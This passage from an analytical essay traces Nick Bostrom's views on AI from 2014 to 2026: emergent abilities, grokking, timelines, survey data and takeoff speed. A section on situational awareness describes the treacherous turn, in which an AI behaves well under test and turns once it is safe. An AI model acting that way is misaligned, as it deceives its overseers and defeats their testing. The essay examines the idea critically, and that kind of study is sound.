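A model that improves steadily in the left-hand column appears in the right-hand column to make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden jump became a fairly smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives no credit for a nearly right answer, and the other gives credit only when the model ranks the correct option first.

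Some jumps can still be real. A program that is 98% correct may not run, and a user cares whether it runs, so gradual improvement in the parts can produce a fairly sudden change in what a model is good for. But somebody with a finer measure might have seen the change coming.

Some jumps in performance also remain when the scoring rule changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. On certain tasks, including some mathematics, the models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, and then began to improve. This happened under both smooth and all-or-nothing scoring rules.

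*Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, a more recent paper, complicates the choice between a real jump and an artefact. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models many times with different random starting points. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, those that learned the task and those that didn't, with few in between. The share of runs that succeeded grew with model size, rather than jumping from none to all. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. Somebody who trains a single model of each size has a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and would then probably conclude that the larger size unlocked the ability. AI companies can rarely afford to train their largest models more than once, so each generation of GPT shows the result of only one run.

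### From toy arithmetic to GPT-4

Grokking in a small network is weak evidence about a jump from one GPT to the next. The network in the division experiment had about 400,000 parameters, and GPT-3 had more than 400,000 times as many. The small network went over a few thousand examples until it had memorised every one, whereas large language models see most of their text only once or a few times. Modular division also has one exact rule, while writing a legal brief or judging an argument probably doesn't.

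There is some evidence of a similar process at larger scale. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined successive snapshots of a 7-billion-parameter language model trained in a single pass over its data. They found that its test performance kept improving after its loss on the related training data had levelled off, and that this happened at different times for different groups of data. A large model may therefore go through thousands of small delayed improvements. Because these are staggered, the model as a whole should improve more smoothly than any one of its skills.

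*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) is more direct evidence about the step that Bostrom mentioned. OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and had also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds at the time, regardless of the outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

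The same report shows how much the size of a jump depends on how it is measured. GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 scored 298, a 40% improvement. OpenAI estimated that these scores ranked around the 10th and 90th percentiles of human candidates. The legal scholar Eric Martínez later argued that the GPT-4 estimate was much too high, and that the model would rank below the 69th percentile against a more typical group of candidates.

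Bostrom was right that GPT-4 could do things GPT-3 couldn't. It is less clear that scaling was the reason, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or training method. His question about what would happen between GPT-4 and GPT-5 has no clear answer either, because OpenAI had also changed its methods by the time it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had already released models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

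Bostrom used grokking only to explain why he couldn't rule out a rapid advance. A single example of an unexpected jump is enough to support that, though it would take much more to show that a jump was probable.

### 2024: machines that respond to a pep talk

In the April 2024 podcast, Bostrom told Bullas that chatbots sometimes do better on a task if the user encourages them, "almost like a pep talk", and that they then "seem to try harder". He said nobody would have expected this "in the days of good old fashioned AI", meaning older programs that followed explicit logical rules. He found the resemblance to people "quite striking" and "almost ridiculous" in some cases. This is his clearest statement of surprise at how human current systems are, but he was comparing them with rule-based AI, and someone who already knew about neural networks might have been less surprised.

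The effect he described is real, at least for some models. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had one language model write instructions, tested them on school mathematics problems, and kept the best ones. With no instruction, Google's PaLM 2 got 34% of the problems right. "Let's think step by step" raised this to 71.8%. The best instruction they found for PaLM 2, which began "Take a deep breath", raised it to 80.2%. Most of the gain probably came from getting the model to write out its working, but the calming phrase did no harm and may have helped.

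Bostrom thought that brains and large transformers probably share "some deeper" structure, visible in the way both generalise, pick up intuitions and find patterns in data, though he said the resemblance might be a coincidence. He added that the models still lacked some elements of human cognition.

A simpler explanation for the effect of pep talks is that the models learned from human writing, in which patient encouragement tends to come before careful work. A system that predicts text will therefore continue an encouraging message with something careful, even if it has nothing like effort or morale. Better evidence for the shared-structure theory comes from networks that learn to recognise photographs. They develop detectors for edges at particular angles, much as the visual cortex does, without imitating any human's behaviour.

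If models resemble people because they learn from human text, they should become stranger as developers rely less on that text and more on rewarding results, because a strategy can succeed without looking like anything a person would do. If the resemblance comes from a structure that any good learner converges on, more of it should last. Some people are dangerous, so neither explanation is much evidence about whether a model's goals are good.

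### 2025 and 2026: what the models know and what they are

In Young and Profiting's *Nick Bostrom*, a 2025 podcast aimed mainly at entrepreneurs, Bostrom pointed out that developers often train AI in artificial environments such as virtual games. He said that once an AI has some situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is, it should be obvious for it to consider that it might be in a simulation. He said there were already "glimmers" of such awareness in current systems, and that the idea might come to have an important influence on their behavior.

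This relates to Bostrom's 2014 idea of the treacherous turn, in which a dangerous AI behaves well until it is safe not to. To do this, an AI must be able to tell a test from the real thing, and none could in 2014. By 2025 he thought he saw early signs of this ability. Awareness of testing could also have the opposite effect, since an AI that can never be sure the test is over has a reason to keep behaving well. Bostrom did not say which effect he expected.

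He was also unwilling to call the models mere tools. In Thought Economics' *Making AI Safe*, probably from 2025, he spoke of "massive uncertainty" about what goes on inside large language models and the agents that companies now build from them. These agents carry out tasks over many steps instead of only answering. He offered two grounds on which it might matter morally how people treat such a system. One is the capacity to suffer. The other, which he held more tentatively, is a conception of itself as lasting through time, along with long-term goals and an ability to form relationships with people. He said it wasn't clear that current systems failed on either ground.

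Clark Barrett, a computer scientist at Stanford whom Thought Economics interviewed for the same article, described language models as "essentially passive objects". Their weights are fixed once training ends, so they take an input, perform a calculation and produce an output, with no real memory or reflection. If he is right, a plain chatbot has a weak claim on Bostrom's second ground, because nothing in it carries over from one conversation to the next. An agent that keeps notes and works towards a goal for days has a stronger claim, even if its weights never change. Barrett's description doesn't settle whether anything in the system can suffer.

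Bostrom and the physicist Brian Greene discussed the question of experience again in World Science Festival's *Artificial Utopia*, and also whether machine creativity differs from human creativity in any way that matters.

Bostrom told Raskin, probably in the first half of 2026, that he uses Anthropic's Claude and other models to answer stray questions, find literature and proofread. He said they can also serve as a "preliminary critic" that raises objections while an idea is still forming. When Raskin asked how he felt about AI overtaking his writing talent, he replied that machines would surpass all human skills and that human capital was "a rapidly depreciating asset".

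### What language models changed in his picture

The change Bostrom has described most clearly is the growth in public attention to AI. He told Bullas that in 2014 most people regarded general AI as science fiction. He had been at a big AI conference in Brussels the day before they spoke, and he attributed governments' new interest mainly to people having used impressive systems themselves. He had told UnHerd the same a few months earlier.

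He has also changed his view of what comes before general AI. He told Bullas that in 2014 it was "not very obvious" how much AI would change the world before a takeoff began. One could imagine systems that had no practical use until a laboratory stumbled on a key insight and turned its project into a superintelligence. He said that "now it looks more like" important applications will arrive first. This is the closest he comes in these interviews to giving up part of the 2014 picture, but he had presented the missing insight only as a possibility, so he was narrowing a range of scenarios rather than withdrawing a prediction.

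Bostrom has committed himself to less about the route to general AI. His 2014 book gave serious attention to other paths, including scanning a human brain and running a copy of it on a computer, but he now rarely mentions them when he talks about the near future. He speaks as though large neural networks will probably lead to general AI, but he has not said in any of these conversations that a language model will become generally intelligent just by being made larger. In 2023 he said he saw no clear barrier to this, and in 2024 he still thought that parts of human cognition were missing. The view in Quillette is more doubtful than his, but does not directly contradict it. It is that language models will find a place in any superintelligence mainly because they are good at conversation.

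## How his timelines shortened

Bostrom's timelines shortened between 2019 and 2026. He went from describing advanced AI as a change for this century to writing that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off". It is hard to say how much they shortened, because he gives no probability for any date in the remarks in the table below, and in several of them he says only that an early arrival is possible.

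Some of the remarks are also hard to date or check. One of the oldest comes from *Sommar i P1*, a Swedish radio series in which well-known guests talk about their lives. Julia Karbing (2022) translated Bostrom's episode for the Effective Altruism Forum as *Nick Bostrom - Sommar i P1 Radio Show*, and wrote in June 2022 that he had taken part "a few years ago". Bostrom mentions that the Swedish edition of *Superintelligence* came out in 2017, so he probably recorded the episode between 2018 and 2020.

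The Spectator's interview with Bostrom, *How can we be certain a machine isn't conscious?* (2022), is dated 9 July, almost five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For 2019 and 2025, Al-Sibai quotes a few of Bostrom's words from interviews with Business Insider and the London Standard. Bostrom also spoke in 2025 to Adam Ford, who interviews researchers about future technology. Shortform's *#2525* (2026) summarises Bostrom's July 2026 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan in the summariser's own words, so it is weaker evidence than a transcript.

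AGI, in the table, stands for artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that is about as capable as people across the board.

| When | Where | Words | What might arrive | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Business Insider, quoted by Al-Sibai | "biggest change we see this century" (climate change won't be it) | Advanced AI, by implication | Expectation, by 2100 |
| About 2019 | Swedish radio, translated by Karbing | "perhaps in the near future" | AI with the capacities of a mouse or a cat | Possibility |
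| About 2019 | The same | "carry the baton a little bit further" | A handover to AI or to upgraded humans | Tentative expectation, no date |
| July 2022 | The Spectator | "some contraction of the timelines" | Unspecified technology, AI in context | Expectation moved earlier, no date |
| July 2022 | The same | "maybe it won't happen, you know, in his lifetime" | The AI transition; "his" refers to Bostrom's son, then eight | Refusal to exclude a late date |
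| November 2023 | Read | "no obvious clear barrier" | AGI beyond human control, in 2024 or 2025 | Refusal to exclude; he did not call it the most likely outcome |
| 2025 | Interview with Adam Ford | "a year or two" | Superintelligence | Refusal to exclude; he thought a longer wait more likely |
| September 2025 | London Standard, quoted by Al-Sibai | "on the track towards" | AGI | Expectation, no date |
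| July 2026 | Joe Rogan's podcast, summarised by Shortform | "within just a few years rather than decades" | Superintelligence | Possibility |
| August 2026 | Homepage of Bostrom | "presumably not very far off" | Superintelligence | Expectation, no date |

By 2026, interviewers treated AI timelines as a standard topic. *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?*, a conversation with Nicholas Thompson on The Most Interesting Thing in AI from 13 May 2026, has a segment called "Timeline predictions". An earlier segment on recursive self-improvement is titled "Are we there yet?"

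### Before ChatGPT

As written, Al-Sibai's garbled sentence about the 2019 interview suggests that AI won't be the century's biggest change. Bostrom almost certainly meant that climate change won't be, because he ranked AI above it as a threat in the same interview. If so, he expected AI to transform the world before 2100. In 2014 he had called a big breakthrough this century "somewhat likely", so he may have become a little more confident by 2019. But in 2019 he was comparing two dangers, and people don't word probabilities very carefully when they do that.

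The radio talk is less urgent than it sounds. Bostrom uses the phrase "perhaps in the near future" about animal-level AI, when he asks how people should treat programs that can do what a mouse can do, given that nobody thinks it acceptable to kick a dog. The line about the baton comes at the end, where he thanks hundreds of earlier generations for building modern civilisation. On that scale, "a little bit further" could easily mean a century.

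Bostrom spoke to the Spectator shortly after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had declared the company's chatbot LaMDA conscious. Bostrom thought LaMDA probably wasn't, but said that other systems might meet the criteria for consciousness now or fairly soon, and that "it is not clear that we are that far away". This forecast is about consciousness, which a machine could have without being very intelligent.

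Of the remarks in the table, the closest to an explicit revision is Bostrom's mention of "some contraction of the timelines for when things will be technologically possible". The Spectator introduces the quote by saying that AI had progressed faster than expected. He didn't say how large the contraction was or which earlier forecast he was measuring it from.

In the same hour he said that the transition might not come in his son's lifetime. The two remarks are compatible, even though a boy who was eight in 2022 has a good chance of living into the 2090s. Someone could, for example, move the date by which they give the transition even odds from 2060 to 2045 and still leave a one-in-eight chance that it comes after 2095. Bostrom had complained in 2014 that the experts he surveyed gave too little probability to very late dates, and in 2022 he evidently still took such dates seriously. He also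 told The Spectator that the uncertainty gave him little reason to bring up his son differently, since you would still want a child to have a happy childhood and "learn the basic stuff".

The words "technologically possible" matter too, since a technology can be possible without anyone building it. Public hostility might prevent superintelligence from being built, as Bostrom had feared when he spoke to Read. In 2025, when the London Standard asked him about his 2019 comparison with climate change, he said that civilisation might destroy itself in some other way before it got "the chance to try our luck with superintelligence". These worries don't affect how soon engineers could build superintelligence, but they do raise the chance that no one ever will. He may therefore now think it more likely both that superintelligence will arrive in the next few years and that it will never arrive.

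### A much older early date

Bostrom's timelines appear to have shortened more since 2014 than since 1998, when he published the paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* His homepage says the paper examines how likely superhuman AI is "within the first third of this century", which runs to 2033.

He doesn't stand by the details, and on his homepage he calls a 2003 article that reviews the same argument "slightly more recent (but still obsolete)". Even so, he was taking a date in the early 2030s seriously when hardly any academics discussed the subject. In the 2014 book he was vaguer about dates and gave more weight to long delays. His statements since 2022 again suggest roughly the period he started with, though he can now point to working systems.

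### "Cannot rule out" and "expect"

Someone could have said in November 2023 that they couldn't exclude superintelligence arriving in 2025, and also that their even-odds date was the middle of 2030. For example, they might have believed that superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it hadn't arrived before. The chance of it arriving within two years would then be 19% (1 − 0.9²), which is too high to rule out, but the chance would take about 6.6 years to reach 50% (0.9^6.6 ≈ 0.5).

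The same calculation for other annual chances gives very different waits:

| Chance each year | Chance within two years | Wait until even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 34 years |
| 5% | 10% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 36% | 3.1 years |
| 29% | 50% | 2 years |

Bostrom's remarks to Read are compatible with every row. If "most likely" means more likely than not, his reluctance to use the phrase suggests an annual chance below about 29%. Nothing he said sets a lower limit, so his even-odds date could have been anywhere from 2026 to some time in the next century. He also hedged by saying only that he couldn't see an "obvious clear" barrier that would "necessarily" prevent such systems. That leaves room for barriers that are hard to see or that would probably, but not certainly, prevent them.

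It's also unclear what he thought might arrive. Read had asked about "the singularity or AGI that does actually supersede any human control", and in his reply Bostrom talked about systems "reaching this level". That could mean a machine as capable as a person, one that people can't control, or a superintelligence, and someone could sensibly give each a different date.

His answer to Ford in 2025 was similar. He couldn't rule out a year or two, partly because some laboratory might find a single missing insight, but he thought a longer wait more likely. The two answers are consistent. If the annual chance stays at 10%, for example, the chance over the next two years is 19% in both 2023 and 2025. The second answer also isn't evidence that his timeline had shortened, because the earliest date he wouldn't rule out moved by two years, from 2025 to 2027, in the two years between the answers.

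A person can keep making this sort of statement for a very long time without being shown wrong. If the chance is 10% each year, there is a 12% chance that nothing has happened after twenty years, and that figure takes more than 28 years to fall below 5%. Listeners would have learned far more from "about 5%" or "about 25%" than from "no obvious clear barrier".

### When 2025 ended without superintelligence

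Nobody had built a superintelligence by the end of 2025, and no AI system had escaped human control in the sense Read meant. This counts somewhat against people who had said it would probably happen by then, but very little against Bostrom.

Someone in late 2023 might have thought it equally likely that the annual chance of superintelligence arriving was 10% or 2%. Two years without superintelligence would have an 81% chance of happening on the 10% view and a 96% chance on the 2% view. By Bayes' rule, two such years should lower their confidence in the 10% view only slightly, from 50% to 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.96), or 46%. If the higher estimate had been 30% a year, their confidence in it would have fallen from 50% to 34%.

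This counts only the fact that superintelligence didn't arrive. Someone following AI also saw what the systems of 2024 and 2025 could do, which is more informative than the absence of superintelligence. Their timeline could reasonably get shorter even though two years had passed without it.

The outcome doesn't prove Bostrom right either. He was describing what people knew in 2023, and later events can't confirm or refute that. A critic would have to show that somebody could have ruled out the two-year window at the time. A decent argument did make it look unlikely. OpenAI took almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so two years allowed for about one more generation of models, and GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. Superintelligence by the end of that year would have required either a single generation to close the whole remaining gap or an idea nobody foresaw. This argument supports a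 low probability, perhaps a few percent, but not zero, because, as Bostrom told Read, nobody knew how big the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be.

### Ahead of the researchers, level with the forecasters

Katja Grace, who had worked through Bostrom's book in detail, later ran the largest surveys of AI researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), she and her colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They repeated the question in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the latest results.

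| Year of survey | Replies | Even odds by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

These dates are later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but their earlier survey set a lower bar, most professions rather than every task.

Bostrom was already speaking of a contraction in timelines when he talked to The Spectator in the summer of 2022. Grace and colleagues were surveying AI researchers that same summer, and the researchers' even-odds date had moved by one year over six years. In the autumn 2023 survey, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was thirteen years earlier. Bostrom therefore shortened his timelines about a year before the average AI researcher did.

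Bostrom shortened his timelines no earlier than people who forecast AI as a hobby or a job, and probably at about the same time and for the same reasons. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public make and update predictions, forecasters brought their dates for general AI forward in the spring of 2022, after several strong new models came out. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in 2025 that the average estimate there had dropped in four years from fifty years away to about five.

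By November 2023, Bostrom's view about the next two years was nearly the average view among researchers. The median respondent to that autumn's survey of people who had published at machine learning conferences gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2027. If half of that chance fell before the end of 2025, the median respondent gave about a 5% chance of it happening in the period that Bostrom wouldn't exclude in his answer to UnHerd.

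The 2023 survey also shows that these dates depend heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the even-odds date was 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for a machine that does every task better and more cheaply, although such a machine could presumably do every job. If careful survey questions can produce such different dates for such similar events, it isn't safe to read a precise date into a phrase like "not very far off".

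In September 2025, the month Bostrom told the London Standard "It's all happening now", one of the best-known believers in short timelines had made his own slightly longer. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. His median date for superintelligence was 2027 when he published it, and 2029 by the time Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him that September. One reason for the change was a study by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, which suggested that AI assistants might be making experienced programmers slower. He also put 10–20% on a long plateau in AI progress.

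Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new research organisation Resolution, has mentioned similar dates. Tom Reed, summarising an interview from June 2026, wrote that Irving "expects full-blown superintelligence could arrive within two to three years". Reed's use of both "expects" and "could" leaves it unclear whether two to three years is Irving's best guess or an early possibility.

Bostrom's remarks from 2026 are consistent with Kokotajlo's date or Irving's. They are also consistent with a date in the late 2030s, since Bostrom has written about the next billion years and would surely consider twelve years "not very far off". They fit the researchers' 2047 less well, and they rule out his being confident that superintelligence won't arrive until the next century.

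### Why he thinks it is closer

Bostrom's main reason throughout has been that AI has improved faster than he expected. In 2025 he told the London Standard that he was "quite impressed" by the speed of recent progress. He had also told UnHerd that scaling up can unlock new abilities without much warning. If abilities can arrive suddenly, they might arrive soon, which is a reason to widen a forecast but doesn't help predict a date.

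At the end of the UnHerd interview, Bostrom said it seemed "a bit too much of a coincidence" that he, of all the people who have lived or might live later, should be alive so close to the moment that might decide the whole future. He said this leads to questions about whether we are living in a simulation, and that people understand little about how all this fits together. He didn't conclude that superintelligence must be further off, but someone who distrusts coincidences could just as well take this one as a reason to doubt the short timeline, or to doubt that so much depends on this century.

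Since 2019, Bostrom has come closest to a quantitative argument in the Rogan interview. According to Shortform, he said that companies release a new model every few weeks and that the computing power available for AI is growing by about 240% a year, through better hardware and much larger investment. At that rate, it would multiply by 3.4 each year and by about 450 over five years. In his 1998 paper, he had also argued partly from hardware, estimating the brain's processing power and when computers would match it. In the interview, he described how fast the inputs to AI are growing but did not say how much computing power a superintelligence needs.

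Growth at that rate can't last. If hardware improves by 40% a year, for example, spending has to grow about 2.4 times a year to account for the rest of the growth, and five more years of that would multiply spending roughly 85-fold. Investors will stop well before then unless AI is earning enormous sums. The yearly chance of superintelligence is therefore probably higher while spending is still climbing than afterwards, so the constant 10% is too simple. If spending levels off around 2030 with no superintelligence in sight, someone who reasons as Bostrom does would have good grounds for a longer timeline than he had in 2026.

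## Whether he still expects a fast or sudden takeoff

Bostrom has never withdrawn the fast scenario. In 2025 he still thought that a single insight might be enough to produce superintelligence, an idea from his 2014 book. He has changed his account of the years before a takeoff, and now expects AI to matter a great deal during them. He has said little since 2019 about how long the takeoff itself would last.

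### When it starts, how long it lasts and whether it jumps

Interviewers usually raise the subject by asking Bostrom whether he expects an "intelligence explosion". They could be asking when takeoff will start, how long it will last, or whether AI's abilities will jump above their earlier trend, so a yes or no doesn't make clear which question he has answered.

A forecaster can move to a shorter timeline and a slower takeoff at the same time. Suppose someone who expected human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence three weeks later now expects human-level AI in 2028, followed by steady improvement to superintelligence in 2038. Under the new forecast, superintelligence arrives seven years sooner, but people have ten years instead of three weeks to deal with machines at about their own level.

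Suppose that getting from the human level to superintelligence takes ten doublings of some measure of ability. In the 2028 case, ability doubles every year, with no jump. In the 2045 case, it doubles about every two days, which would be an enormous jump if each earlier doubling had taken a year. But a three-week takeoff could also come at the end of a smooth curve. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the fifth take about 23 days in total. Anyone plotting the curve would have had almost two years of warning. A jump can also happen without a short takeoff, if a breakthrough carries AI from well below the human level to just above it and progress then returns to its old pace.

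Researchers use "slow takeoff" in more than one sense. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used it in a 2018 essay for a future in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He wanted to know whether AI would have large effects before superintelligence. Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay in 2021, called it "disingenuous" to describe this as AI having a larger impact sooner. Suppose Christiano expects AI to start transforming the economy in 2035 and to become superintelligent in 2040, while Yudkowsky expects it to do little until it becomes superintelligent in 2033. Christiano then expects large effects five years before superintelligence, but two years later than Yudkowsky does.

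A takeoff that is slow in Christiano's sense could still go from human-level AI to superintelligence in a year or two, a pace Bostrom would call moderate.

### "What we've all been doing wrong"

The clearest sign that Bostrom still takes a sudden leap seriously is his 2025 interview with Adam Ford. He said he couldn't rule out superintelligence within a year or two, though he thought it would probably take longer, because he suggested that one insight at some laboratory into what "we've all been doing wrong" might be enough to produce it.

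This is essentially his argument from 2014, when he imagined programmers missing one key insight for a long time. In both versions, the world already has everything a superintelligence needs except one idea. He gave neither version a probability.

He has reversed the argument, though. In the book he asked readers to suppose that human-level AI arrived late, which helped explain why the leap would be so big, since computers and data would have been accumulating in the meantime. With Ford he used a missing insight to explain why superintelligence might arrive early. He no longer needs the long delay, because AI companies have already built enormous data centres to train and run their current models, and anybody who found a better method could use those data centres straight away.

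The starting point has also changed. The machine in the 2014 passage performs poorly until the insight comes, but by 2025 AI could already write software and pass professional exams. The newer version is somewhat easier to believe because it requires a smaller improvement.

It is also plausible that AI developers are all doing something wrong. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a few thousand times as many tokens. The comparison isn't quite fair, because children also learn by seeing and touching things, and evolution gave them a head start. Still, it suggests that a much more efficient way of learning may exist.

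The size of the jump would depend on how much more efficient the new method was. If computing power goes on growing about 3.4-fold a year, the rate that Shortform reports from Bostrom's conversation with Rogan, an insight that let developers get more out of the same computers would be worth this much ordinary growth:

| Gain in efficiency from one insight | Growth in computing power that it replaces |
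|---|---|
| 3 times | 11 months |
| 10 times | 1.9 years |
| 100 times | 3.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.6 years |

The public is used to big improvements every year, so a threefold gain would hardly look like a discontinuity to them. The leap Bostrom described in 2014 probably requires a gain nearer the one in the bottom row. Nobody knows whether even five or six years' growth in computing power would be enough to reach superintelligence.

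Bostrom's remark to Ford about an insight also leaves open how long the takeoff would last. An insight that brought AI just up to the human level would start a takeoff that might last for years, while one that took AI well past that level would mean the takeoff was over almost as soon as it began.

### Explosions, growth and ceilings

When Fridman asked him about an intelligence explosion in 2020, Bostrom said that the notion starts to break down when you look at it too closely. He asked "just how explosive does something have to be" to count, and whether it had to happen literally overnight. He guessed that he thought an explosion somewhat more likely than the average AI researcher did.

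That doesn't commit him to much, since the median respondent to his own survey had put only a 10% chance on such a leap within two years. Someone who said 15% would be "somewhat" above that, and so perhaps would someone who said 30%. But he had made the same comparison with the same result in 2014, so he had evidently not weakened his view by 2020. His question about the word "explosive" was also fair, since in the example he plotted in the book, a system's capacity grows a thousandfold in about 18 months, and he called that an explosion.

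He also told Fridman that human-level intelligence seemed very unlikely to be a ceiling. In May 2026 he returned to recursive self-improvement and the physical limits of intelligence in a conversation with Nicholas Thompson. There is certainly a lot of room for intelligence beyond that of the human brain. In the 2014 book he pointed out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor of the time ran at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million.

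Such figures show how far a takeoff might go but very little about how fast it would go. Speeds far above a human runner's were also possible, but after trains overtook runners in the early nineteenth century, it took more than a century to build a rocket fast enough to put a satellite into orbit, in 1957. Bostrom needs a high ceiling for an intelligence explosion to be possible, but a high ceiling is also compatible with a takeoff that lasts fifty years.

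In BCG Henderson Institute's *Deep Utopia with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom told the economist Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak, who is sceptical of grand claims about AI, that in some scenarios "maybe the economy would be doubling every few months". An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, whereas one growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

The figure is less extreme than one in his 2014 book, where he repeated a calculation by Robin Hanson. Hanson estimated that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in the hunter-gatherer era, 909 years in the farming era and 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each change of era shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 140 to 250. Another change of that size would shorten it to between nine and sixteen days, which Bostrom rounded to two weeks. Both times he was describing possible scenarios rather than making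 forecasts, so the newer figure shouldn't be read as a retreat.

An economy that doubles every few months is also different from a short takeoff. Factories and power stations have to multiply at that pace, and they may do so only after superintelligence exists. The takeoff before that could have lasted a month or twenty years. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, a repeat of a conversation with the mathematician Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom said that people might reach a "solved world", in which machines can do practically everything that needs doing, "perhaps not long after the machine intelligence transition". He evidently expects technology to advance very quickly once superintelligence arrives, but we can't infer from this how long the transition takes.

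A talk by Bostrom that the video publisher Big Think released in November 2025 can't be counted as evidence of what he thought at that time, because it is unclear when he recorded it. Its description gives him a post that ended in 2024, and his Oxford institute closed in April of that year, according to *the misfit prodigy*, a chapter of the 2025 book *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. This suggests that he recorded the talk by the spring of 2024, more than eighteen months before its release. But Big Think may have copied an old biography, since even in 2026 Levy's introduction gave him a job he no longer held.

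### Has the clock started?

Bostrom came closest to a retreat in April 2024, when he told Bullas that it "now looks more like" AI will have important applications before takeoff begins. This was a move towards a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, which concerns how much AI changes the world before superintelligence. But Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the stage after AI reaches the human level, and his remark was about the period before that. His view of takeoff in his own sense hadn't changed, and he could still expect it to take a week.

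Bostrom also did not tell Bullas that progress had been more gradual than he expected, or that AI had stayed at roughly the human level for longer than he expected. He would have had some grounds for saying so. If GPT-4, released in March 2023, was roughly human-level, then the takeoff has already lasted more than three and a half years, which rules out a fast takeoff of minutes, hours or days. A fast takeoff is still possible only if AI has not yet reached roughly human level.

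Bostrom can reasonably hold this view. He measured takeoff from the point when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult in all areas, and he told Bullas that language models still lacked some elements of human cognition. GPT-4 couldn't start a new job, learn from colleagues for six months and remember most of it, as an ordinary adult can. But AI's abilities are so uneven that people may never agree on when it matched an adult. By 2026 it was superhuman in a much wider range of areas than when Bostrom spoke to Fridman in 2020, but some of the gaps remained.

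Uneven abilities could make a takeoff look short even when progress hasn't sped up. A system might be far better than any person at nineteen tasks out of twenty and slowly improving at the twentieth. It wouldn't be human-level yet, because an ordinary adult could still beat it at that task. When it caught up, it would already greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, which is Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The takeoff from human level to superintelligence would then have taken no time, even though the system had improved steadily and visibly for years.

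### Is one insight enough?

Critics of the single-insight argument say that intelligence involves many abilities, including reasoning, memory, perception and planning, and that a single idea seems unlikely to supply whatever is missing from all of them. AI research has also advanced through decades of small steps. If intelligence is a collection of good parts, as Hanson thinks, improving one part makes the whole somewhat better but never transforms it.

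Language models have weakened this objection. Developers trained a network to predict text, and it learned some translation, arithmetic and programming without a separate module for each. A single change to the way networks learn could therefore improve many abilities at once, which would have been harder to believe in 2014.

But language models also show that a key insight can take years to produce results. The transformer, published in 2017, is probably the best candidate for such an insight since Bostrom's book came out. It was indispensable to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In the five years between, engineers also had to build larger computers, collect more text and learn how to train networks that kept going wrong, so progress came in stages.

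Critics also object to the hardware overhang, the spare computing power that Bostrom expected a new AI to expand into. They argue that a serious project will already be using about the best computers it can get, so it will have little left to scale up with. This was a good objection to the book's example of a personal computer. It is weaker against the version he gave Ford, in which the surplus comes from the insight itself. A company whose computers were all busy would suddenly have a thousand times as many as it needed for the same work, and a model that had taken three months to train would take a little over two hours.

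Critics also say that several of Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff assume their conclusions. The gap between a village idiot and Einstein may be small on the full scale of possible minds, but an AI that improves slowly could still take a long time to cross it. Likewise, a system whose general reasoner overtakes its specialised techniques will take off fast only if the reasoner is already improving very fast. Both arguments work fairly well as descriptions of how a sudden takeoff might happen, but not as forecasts.

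The last group of objections is about the physical world. New technologies need experiments, prototypes and factories, and even a superintelligence would have to wait for parts to arrive, metal to cool and cells to divide. These delays apply mainly to what a machine can do after it becomes superintelligent. Research on AI itself takes place mostly inside computers, so a takeoff could happen faster than new physical technologies can be built. There would still be some delay, because AI researchers learn a great deal by training models and seeing what happens, which takes computing time.

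Together, the objections make the single insight unlikely as the main route but don't rule it out. They are strongest against a takeoff lasting days and much weaker against one lasting a year, which leaves time for several rounds of training and a lot of building.

### Toby Ord's doubts

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and former colleague of Bostrom's, explained in an interview with Rob Wiblin on 2 July 2026 why he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

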